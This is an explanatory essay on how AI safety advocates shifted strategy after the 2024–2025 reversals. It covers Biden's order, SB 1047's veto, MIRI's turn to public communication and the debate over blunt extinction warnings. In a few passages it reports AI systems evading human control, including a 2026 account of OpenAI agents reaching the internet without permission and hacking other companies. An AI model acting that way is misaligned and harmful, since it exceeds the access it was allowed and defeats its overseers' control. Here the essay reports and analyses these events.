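# How AI safety advocates changed strategy after the political reversal of 2024–2025

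## What advocates had gained by 2024, and how much of it was undone

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They fear misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help develop a biological weapon. They also fear loss of human control, in which a company builds a system that pursues something its developers did not intend and nobody manages to correct it or switch it off in time. They worry most about losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

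In 2023 and the first half of 2024, these advocates gained a lot from governments, especially President Joe Biden's administration. Between September 2024 and June 2025, a veto by California's governor and a change of president undid or weakened much of this.

### People, money and legal forms

The movement grew out of research. Its older organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, began with technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Much of the early money and many of the staff came from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The frontier developers, the companies that train the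 most capable models, are on the other side of most policy questions. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Advocates and developers often knew each other well, and some people had worked in both camps.

American law limits what each type of organisation may do with its money. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can receive tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. Groups often pair these forms. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, has a separate Action Fund for lobbying.

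### The insider strategy of 2023

Advocates in this period relied mostly on an insider strategy. They sought influence by giving expert advice to officials and companies, rather than by mobilising the public through mass communication, coalitions, campaigns and elections. This was practical because, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials suddenly needed a view on a technology that few of them knew. The people who had thought longest about its worst outcomes were willing to explain it to them.

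Advocates began by explaining the risk to the public and to lawmakers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers, and some of the signatories testified to the Senate that summer. Other briefings were much less formal. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounted in 2024 how a former girlfriend agreed to explain AI risk to Scott Wiener, a California state senator, and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. Wiener went on to write the most contested AI bill in the country, but he had also been going to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, so the briefing alone doesn't explain the bill.

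Funders also supported people who would stay in policy work. Coefficient Giving funded fellowships that placed staff with technical training in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also funded think-tank researchers who could draft a standard or comment on a bill. Some of these ties extended to the Biden White House.

Officials then asked the companies for promises. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection pledged at the White House to have insiders and outside experts test their models before release, to guard their model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy a model) and to share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these promises, but they established a list of things that a responsible developer does, and officials soon carried parts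 of that list into firmer documents.

### Biden's order, Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The largest gains came within about a week. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions that it assigned to over 50 federal bodies. Much of it dealt with workers' rights, discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, and safety advocates were only one of the constituencies it served.

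Advocates' concerns appear most clearly in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register. The order defines it as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks. The last example, previously the concern of a small research community, is evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

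The working part of the order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Within 90 days the Commerce Department had to require developers of such models to report three things to the government:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process;
- who held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

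Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The section gave officials no power to block a model's release based on a report, and the whole scheme rested on an executive order that the next president could revoke unilaterally.

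On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or by design. They took on no binding duties but agreed to keep meeting.

The US AI Safety Institute was founded the same month, November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their new models before and after release. Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute.

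### The fight over SB 1047

A pledge had become a reporting duty, and the next step would have been a statute. Wiener tried to pass one in California, Senate Bill 1047. He said it was meant to codify safety testing that companies had already agreed to with Biden and other leaders (CalMatters, 2024).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also included damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information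 that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to set out how they would test for critical harm and under what conditions they would order a shutdown. Developers had to publish a redacted copy, give the state attorney general the full text on request, report safety incidents and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which Biden's order had not done. It let the attorney general sue developers and protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations. It provided for a new Board of Frontier Models to oversee updates to the rules and a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

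The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive organisation. According to Astral Codex Ten, the progressive group wanted CalCompute, the computing cluster, and someone made a deal to put its wish list and the safety advocates' into one bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Elon Musk and more than 125 actors, directors and other people in entertainment did too. By the end, the campaign had moved some way beyond expert advice. The two sides also fought over polling. After supporters accused opponents of asking a slanted question,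 people from both camps agreed on a wording, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed California's AI safety bill. Anthropic was hesitant at first but viewed the bill more favourably after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned most loudly against it, and the start-up investor Y Combinator had criticised it early (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024).

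Some of the most significant opposition came from Democrats in Congress. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". When Politico suggested that she wanted to hurt Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, she told KQED that the matter had "nothing to do with elections". Eight House Democrats from California wrote to the governor on 15 August, and two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), followed with a longer letter to the Speaker of the State Assembly.

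They mainly argued that nobody yet knew how to do what the bill demanded. They said the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind it were "significantly underdeveloped", and that experts disagreed even about definitions. They also thought the bill would discourage developers from open release, in which a company publishes a model for anyone to use and modify, and that this would entrench the largest firms. To keep people from making weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools required. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended other California laws against preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but on this subject they wanted the state to defer to the federal government. They liked the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

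The objection that testing was immature was serious, because annual audits are hard to do without an agreed method. Supporters could answer that the bill required reasonable care without prescribing a particular test, and that the companies had promised to test anyway. The advice to wait for Washington was weaker, since Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave final approval the next day, 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill sorted models by cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He wrote that it would burden even basic uses of a large system and ignore whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe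 before acting, and said a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence. He cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute as a sign that such evidence was coming.

Supporters did not believe Newsom. Alexander wrote that nobody wanted stricter rules for small models, that opponents had demanded guarantees that small developers would be exempt, and that Newsom was more likely returning a favor to Silicon Valley allies such as the investor Ron Conway. The claim about Newsom's motive is an inference from the losing side, which relied on anonymous sources. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times earlier that month that the outcome of such bills "depends on who the last person on the call was". It is not publicly known how much his decision was influenced by lobbying rather than by the argument.

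People began discussing a different strategy almost immediately. Rob Wiblin, a host of the EA-aligned podcast *80,000 Hours*, asked whether people worried about extinction should ally with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to support a much larger bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, urged them not to become "just another generic left-wing cause" and suggested breaking that bill into smaller pieces, such as audits or whistleblower protection.

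### From the election to the renaming of the institute

Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, but AI mattered little to voters in the campaign. In December, in *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, co-hosts Lee and Ball asked Askonas, a politics professor with good contacts among Washington conservatives, what to expect. Askonas thought the incoming vice president, JD Vance, would rank China first among AI threats, then censorship, then economic effects, and a few other things before "AI safety". He added that relatively senior civil servants at a meeting he had attended the year before were far more sceptical of safety arguments than some technical experts. This is one man's impression of a closed meeting, but if it is accurate, some officials doubted those arguments while Biden was still president.

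Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. It is item 59 of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the opening paragraphs, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of that rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Trump also told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden, including one on AI from October 2024.

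Three days later, a second order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to draw up an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies therefore did not have to drop all their earlier work at once, but any of it could still be undone.

On 11 February Vance spoke in Paris, at the third summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley. The French hosts had already changed its name to the AI Action Summit. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he told the audience, in the transcript that Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) provides, having first ruled out AI safety as his subject. Vance made four points:

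- American AI would remain the world's gold standard.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- The administration would keep AI's growth favourable to workers.

The most widely repeated line from JD Vance's speech in Paris was that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* reports that he also conceded that not every safety concern should be dismissed. The United States then declined to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters.

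The change did not come from Washington alone. European leaders in Paris also made competition their main concern, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), although the European Union had until recently been the model for strict AI rules. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank on extreme risks, called the contrast between the Bletchley and Paris summits perhaps the best illustration of how political interest rises and falls. Whittlestone listed new governments, competing priorities and a sharper sense of rivalry over AI as possible explanations, but did not choose between them.

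The AI Safety Institute survived under another name. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had too long passed "under the guise of national security", but the tasks he listed were more moderate. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits evasion of human control, which Biden's order had included, although CAISI was to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems. CAISI was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

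In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing it as the old core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, instead saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The remaining testing work supports MacKenzie's view, while the new task of opposing foreign regulation supports Carvao's.

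By the middle of 2025 the position was as follows.

| Gain | Legal form | What was left by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledges, July 2023 | Voluntary promises | No formal withdrawal, and still no means of enforcement |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Presidential order, with a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | Revoked on 20 January 2025; work done under it placed under review |
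| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Non-binding declaration by governments | Summits continued with a different focus; no US signature in Paris |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Office within NIST, with no statute behind it | Renamed CAISI; voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks kept |
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | State bill that never became law | Vetoed; Newsom appointed experts to advise on a replacement |

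## From research to public communication: MIRI and others, 2024–2026

MIRI changed its strategy before any of these losses, so the political reversal can't explain the move. In January 2024, almost nine months before Newsom's veto and ten before Trump's election, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected technical alignment research to succeed in time, and the response to their warnings in 2023 had made them a little more hopeful about governments.

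### Why MIRI stopped relying on research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It tried several research programmes, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the latest, begun in 2017, had "largely failed".

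Malo Bourgon succeeded Soares as chief executive in 2023 and explained the new strategy in the January 2024 update. Stewart, who joined MIRI's communications team soon afterwards, summarised it as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time, combined with relative hope for agreements between governments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems smarter than humans may be only a few years away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years.
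2. If anyone builds such systems with roughly today's understanding, humanity will very probably lose control of them and die out.
3. Alignment research, at MIRI or elsewhere, is very unlikely to solve this in time.
4. Researchers therefore need much more time, which an international agreement to halt progress could give them.
5. The public and policymakers have turned out to be more receptive to such arguments than MIRI expected.

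Bourgon concluded that MIRI should work first for an international halt and use communications to support that aim. Research would continue, probably at a lower priority.

The fifth premise was based on events in 2023. In March, Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. His article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In December, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a bipartisan forum by asking his sixteen guests, including Bourgon, how likely AI was to cause a doomsday scenario.

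MIRI had been gloomy about alignment since at least 2021, so its plans changed largely because of its new hope about governments. Bourgon still wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. Many other safety researchers reject the second and third premises, and anyone who thinks alignment work is making useful progress has good reason to continue it. One MIRI staff member also dissented in a note to the update, expecting more from technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision-makers than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

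### The communications strategy of May 2024

That May, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, published a detailed plan to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" (MIRI, 2024). She wrote that humanity should build smarter-than-human AI once it knows how to do so safely, and that never building it would be tragic. In the meantime, she asked governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, hardware controls and procedures they would need to halt development if they later chose to.

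Politicians build coalitions by trading concessions, and Duleba feared that this would weaken any law until it was ineffective. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. SB 1047's backers made compromises of the kind she distrusted, and Newsom still vetoed the bill.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to stay within the "Overton window" (the range of ideas that people in politics treat as acceptable) and not to waste credibility on seeming weird. She refused for three reasons. Many other organisations already took this pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly,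 she thought a worldwide halt was such a large demand that only the full argument could motivate people to meet it. She accepted that some people might take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it for a while.

The plan divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as books and explainers, should stay useful for years, while wave content, such as interviews and social media posts, responds to the news. Someone might first hear of the risk on a talk show, look up MIRI's website or a book, and then follow MIRI's accounts for regular reminders. Duleba wanted to build the rock content first: a new website, a short book for general readers, and an online reference for the details the book would leave out.

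MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach policymakers' advisers, especially those with national security experience. It addressed the general public too, because elected officials want to please voters. It left protests and grassroots organising to other groups.

Outsiders saw little of this work in the first year. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe admitted that the team had missed its launch dates for the website and that some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. Duleba had concluded by the spring that staff disagreed too much about how audiences think. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught people who struggle with technical arguments. Writers in each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would deliberately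 err toward publishing work before it was fully satisfied with it.

### Money and staff

MIRI was small for an organisation that wanted to stop an industry worldwide. It had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022, according to Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. Its spending fell that year to the lowest level since 2019, then rose again as MIRI hired communicators and policy researchers.

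| Year | MIRI's spending | Staff and reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | $5.4–7.7 million a year | Spending highest in 2020 and lowest in 2022 |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Communications team of two in January, with three hires by the end of April; $16 million in reserve at year's end (projected) |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | About seven in communications, counting Yudkowsky and Soares; $10 million in reserve before new donations |
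| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | Plans to hire; spending could exceed $10 million |

MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations in 2026 (MIRI, 2025). Most of the research money was for technical governance, which at MIRI means working out how governments could halt AI development and check that others had done the same. A new team, which began with two people in early 2024, studied whether inspectors could monitor the computing hardware used for frontier models, and drafted an international agreement in 2025. MIRI kept only a small amount of alignment research in-house.

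MIRI did not know whether donors who had paid for research would also pay for communications. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million towards a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 people gave. New donors outnumbered returning ones but provided 38 per cent of the individual donations, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Although MIRI now addressed the general public, it still relied on a few rich donors. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million.

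### The book and its effects

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They explain that engineers "grow" modern AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose the systems' goals. They propose an international ban, and MIRI released a draft treaty alongside the book.

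*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it also reached number eight in nonfiction on Apple Books. No sales total appears to be public. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* estimated a 78 per cent chance that it would sell 20,000 to 99,999 copies in its first year. MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned.

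Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were polarised. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. David Shariatmadari, The Guardian's nonfiction books editor, found it clear, though its conclusions were "hard to swallow", and thought that anyone who cared about the future had a duty to read it. The reviewer for Lawfare, a national security publication, judged the central thesis unproven, saying the book had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

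MIRI (2025) called the launch a success in its December newsletter, though in a fundraising appeal the day before it had said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Millions of people had watched interviews with the authors, and several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI did not name the members and said it did not know how much of this would lead to action.

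MIRI had no good way of measuring its influence. MIRI (2025) advertised that month for an analyst to track which messages worked, more than a year after Duleba had written that the effects of different media were hard to measure. When donors pressed for measurable results in the online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member replied that MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without exhaustively justifying every one. That is a reasonable way to run experiments, but it gives donors little evidence about which ones succeeded.

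The clearest public sign that the book reached Congress came in January 2026, when Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, held up a copy in the chamber (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). Much stronger influences on opinion soon followed. *One Year Closer* also describes how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and, by July 2026, were hacking other companies. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. That turned a growing willingness to talk about extinction into an "avalanche", according to the weekly news roundup *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would be hard to separate the book's effect from that of these events.

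MIRI had material ready when people started paying attention. It gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book on the anniversary, and Soares (2026) made the case to readers of the news site Zeteo in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. MIRI had also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. Duleba had planned for moments like this, when news coverage sends people to longer explanations.

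### Other groups that turned to the public

80,000 Hours is a career-advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism. In early 2025 it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030. Later that year it launched AI in Context, a video channel for viewers who had never heard of the movement. Its page *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies its video about the book, lists several critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares, and directs viewers to training and jobs. 80,000 Hours now reaches far more people than it did with career advice alone, but it still wants some of them to work on the problem, whereas MIRI mainly wants them to support a halt.

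ControlAI, founded in 2023, was a campaign group from the start, so it changed its message more than its methods. In early 2024 it was campaigning for a ban on deepfakes. It now opens its web page *Superintelligent AI* with the risk of extinction and asks visitors to support a ban on developing superintelligence. The group also lobbies legislators directly, and by December 2025 scores of British parliamentarians had joined its call to regulate the most powerful systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Miotti (2026), argued that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot.

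The Center for AI Safety changed less. It had already addressed the public with its 2023 extinction statement, and it continued its research. After MIRI's book came out, the center used the attention MIRI had attracted to bring people to its own, broader material. *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* offered a summary, a newsletter and the center's textbook.

### Whether blunt warnings cost credibility

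Some advocates think that talk of extinction makes the speaker sound like a crank. They would rather discuss job losses or terrorists who use chatbots to make biological weapons, which officials find easier to take seriously. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online material, gave four replies:

- People notice when someone is arguing about an issue that he privately considers secondary, and they trust him less.
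- Candour works better in practice. Soares recalled dinners at which guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official answered that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity.
- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop a company from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to introduce people to the subject gradually.

The first reply works only against people who hide their real views. An advocate who sincerely worries about biological weapons is not being dishonest by talking about them. The second rests on Soares's own conversations, and officials who agree to dinner with him are probably more receptive than most. But respected people did endorse the book despite its title. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, praised its proposals for global guardrails but said he was sceptical that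 AI was on course to cause extinction. One reader commenting on *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that a more timid title would have made such endorsements less striking.

Both sides can cite what happened to the US AI Safety Institute. Testing for the more familiar risks survived the change of government, while evasion of human control dropped off the official list, which favours the cautious approach. Soares could answer with his third point, that voluntary tests for the familiar risks do nothing to prevent superintelligence.

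Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk and is herself worried about superintelligence, objected to the book for a different reason in *More Was Possible*. She criticised the idea that anything which draws attention to AI risk must be good, because different accounts of the danger lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies train frontier models on tens of thousands. Collier argued that this restriction makes sense only if AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it. Humanity would then have one chance to get alignment right, and researchers could learn almost nothing from today's models about the system that matters. If progress is more continuous, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and correct them.

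Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on a sudden jump. Collier disagreed, and complained that the book barely explains why anyone should expect one. The incidents of summer 2026 bear on both positions because they showed that developers could lose control of their agents, as MIRI had warned, but also gave researchers failures to study before anyone had built a superintelligence.

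## The first post-mortems, early to mid-2025

MIRI had changed course before the political losses, but most of the groups that advised officials had not. After Trump's return, these groups had to decide whether an approach that worked in 2023 could work again. Six days after Vance's speech in Paris, Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that it could not. He thought the risks were real but objected to how advocates sought influence, and he doubted that more effort or a new name would fix their approach.

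### Why expert advice lost its value

Leicht's main example of early success was Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit. Sunak met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, and Leicht credited those meetings with both the summit and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Officials then had so few people to ask about AI that anyone who could explain it well had some freedom to attach policy recommendations to their explanations.

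By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought. They no longer wanted basic briefings, so experts who came to advocate for a policy now needed allies and political capital, like any other lobbyist.

Advocates also no longer looked neutral. In 2023 they could tell a conservative that AI was a matter of national security and a liberal that it was about restraining big technology companies. Two years later, a Republican who heard the national security argument would ask whether Democrats had wanted the same thing the year before. An aide could find an expert's position on SB 1047 with one search. *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, an earlier essay by Leicht, had described another weakness. Many of the organisations that test AI models shared funders with policy groups that wanted governments to rely on such tests, so opponents could easily allege a conflict of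 interest.

Survey evidence supports about half of this account. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. The officials felt uncertain about AI's effects and unprepared to make policy on it, which fits Leicht's picture of politicians who wanted help. But he also wrote that advocates in 2023 were working on a blank piece of paper, and the survey is evidence against that. Republican officials already supported government regulation of AI, and policies on safety, fairness and unemployment, less than Democrats did, although the parties differed less about AI's likely effects. Members of Congress may have been less divided, but the fights of 2024 probably deepened an existing party split.

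A reader replying to Leicht compared the situation to the 1950s American debate over a nuclear test ban. Scientists had relied on their expertise to argue for a ban. Then equally qualified scientists questioned whether it was feasible or useful, which weakened both the proposal and the public's view of scientists as objective. Something similar happened when academics took opposite sides on SB 1047.

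### Three levers that advocates lacked

Politicians now had plenty of information about AI, but advocates needed them to treat safety as a priority. Leicht named three ways to achieve this, none of which he thought the safety movement could use: vocal public support, a party platform, and policies modest enough to pass without a fight.

Poll respondents usually support safety rules, as they did in the jointly worded poll on SB 1047, but that support does not show how much the issue matters to them. AI safety does not appear when pollsters ask people to rank their concerns, and Leicht could find no high-ranking issue that advocates might attach it to. Their opponents could present fast AI development as economic growth, less bureaucracy or American supremacy, which voters already care about. Leicht traced part of the problem to an early decision by effective altruists to build an elite movement,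 whose organisations, leaders and arguments suited experts and would be hard to adapt for the general public.

A cause can succeed without much public enthusiasm if a major party adopts it. The party will eventually win a majority and have a chance to pass its programme, and its opponents usually find it hard to repeal everything. AI safety had annoyed Republicans without winning this kind of commitment from Democrats. According to Leicht, no notable Democrat had campaigned on achievements in AI regulation, and few had defended the AI Safety Institute or answered Vance's speech. He called safety "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but not enough for a general Democratic victory to carry it into law. He had little hope that Democrats would make it a priority in 2026 or 2028.

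The Democrats' silence is weak evidence for Leicht's argument, because he was writing four weeks after the inauguration, when they had many other things to respond to. The history of SB 1047 supports him better. A Democratic legislature passed the bill and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Republicans could dismiss the bill as a Democratic idea even though Democrats had never agreed on it.

The remaining option is to avoid attention. Some commentators use "Secret Congress" to describe bills that pass with votes from both parties because hardly anyone is watching. This only works for policies without major drawbacks, because one party can gain by publicizing and attacking a policy that has them. Safety rules might cost money and slow growth, and many politicians feared they would help China. They were also politically damaging for Republicans, who had promised deregulation.

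Leicht did not expect events to create the missing political pressure. Support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the first serious AI accident could be a much larger catastrophe, and politicians might have no chance to learn from it.

*AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply posted on the online forum LessWrong by a self-described outsider, put even more weight on public support. The writer argued that politicians act only once voters want something, and that most voters treat a warning of extinction as they treat climate change, agreeing that someone should act but doing nothing more about it. A commenter answered that preventing AI from killing everyone was still what they cared about, even if it was unattractive politics. Both could be right, since the commenter was explaining the movement's purpose rather than disputing how voters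 respond. MIRI had accepted the commenter's position and was trying to change voters' views.

### Two warnings

Leicht did not offer a new programme in the February essay. He warned against two responses that he thought would tempt advocates.

Some advocates wanted to rename their work AI security without changing the agenda, hoping that Republicans would like it better. Leicht thought officials would soon notice if a head of AI security asked Congress for the same limits on open release, and gave the same warnings about loss of control, as a head of AI safety had the year before. Advocates had already added secure data centres and strict controls on chip exports to their demands, and this had not changed their reputation. Leicht argued that they would have to give something up to win Republicans. For example, many advocates worried that treating AI as a security matter would speed up a race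 between countries, and a group that still said so would struggle to present itself as a security organisation.

One reader agreed that safety and security were different but thought the difference could be useful. The reader defined safety as concern about the harm we might do to others, and security as concern about the harm that might come to us. Governments that think in terms of national interest may respond only to arguments about security. Using those arguments would change the case for AI policies, but it leaves open whether the policies would change too. In his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, Leicht disputed in March the common view that AI was bound to become a national security matter, and he wrote in May that obvious political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties.

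The other temptation was to take quick wins that would do lasting political damage. Leicht named three kinds:

- pressing for the strictest possible enforcement of the agreements and laws that remained, in Europe and elsewhere;
- backing broad state AI bills, or preparing for another fight like SB 1047;
- joining new coalitions, such as with established industries worried about jobs or environmentalists opposed to data centres.

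He thought each would tie advocates to other people's mistakes. If a state passed a large AI bill and one badly written clause drove a few start-ups away, opponents would blame the safety movement and cite the example in the next debate. He saw little benefit to offset this risk, because he did not think laws in places like Texas would shape what the most powerful systems did. He suggested that advocates might publicly distance themselves from such bills.

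This reasoning is weaker for California, where most frontier developers are based. In his essay on Newsom's veto, Leicht had written that officials would often have to enforce safety rules there, whoever made them. A California law could therefore affect the companies directly, as a Texas law might not.

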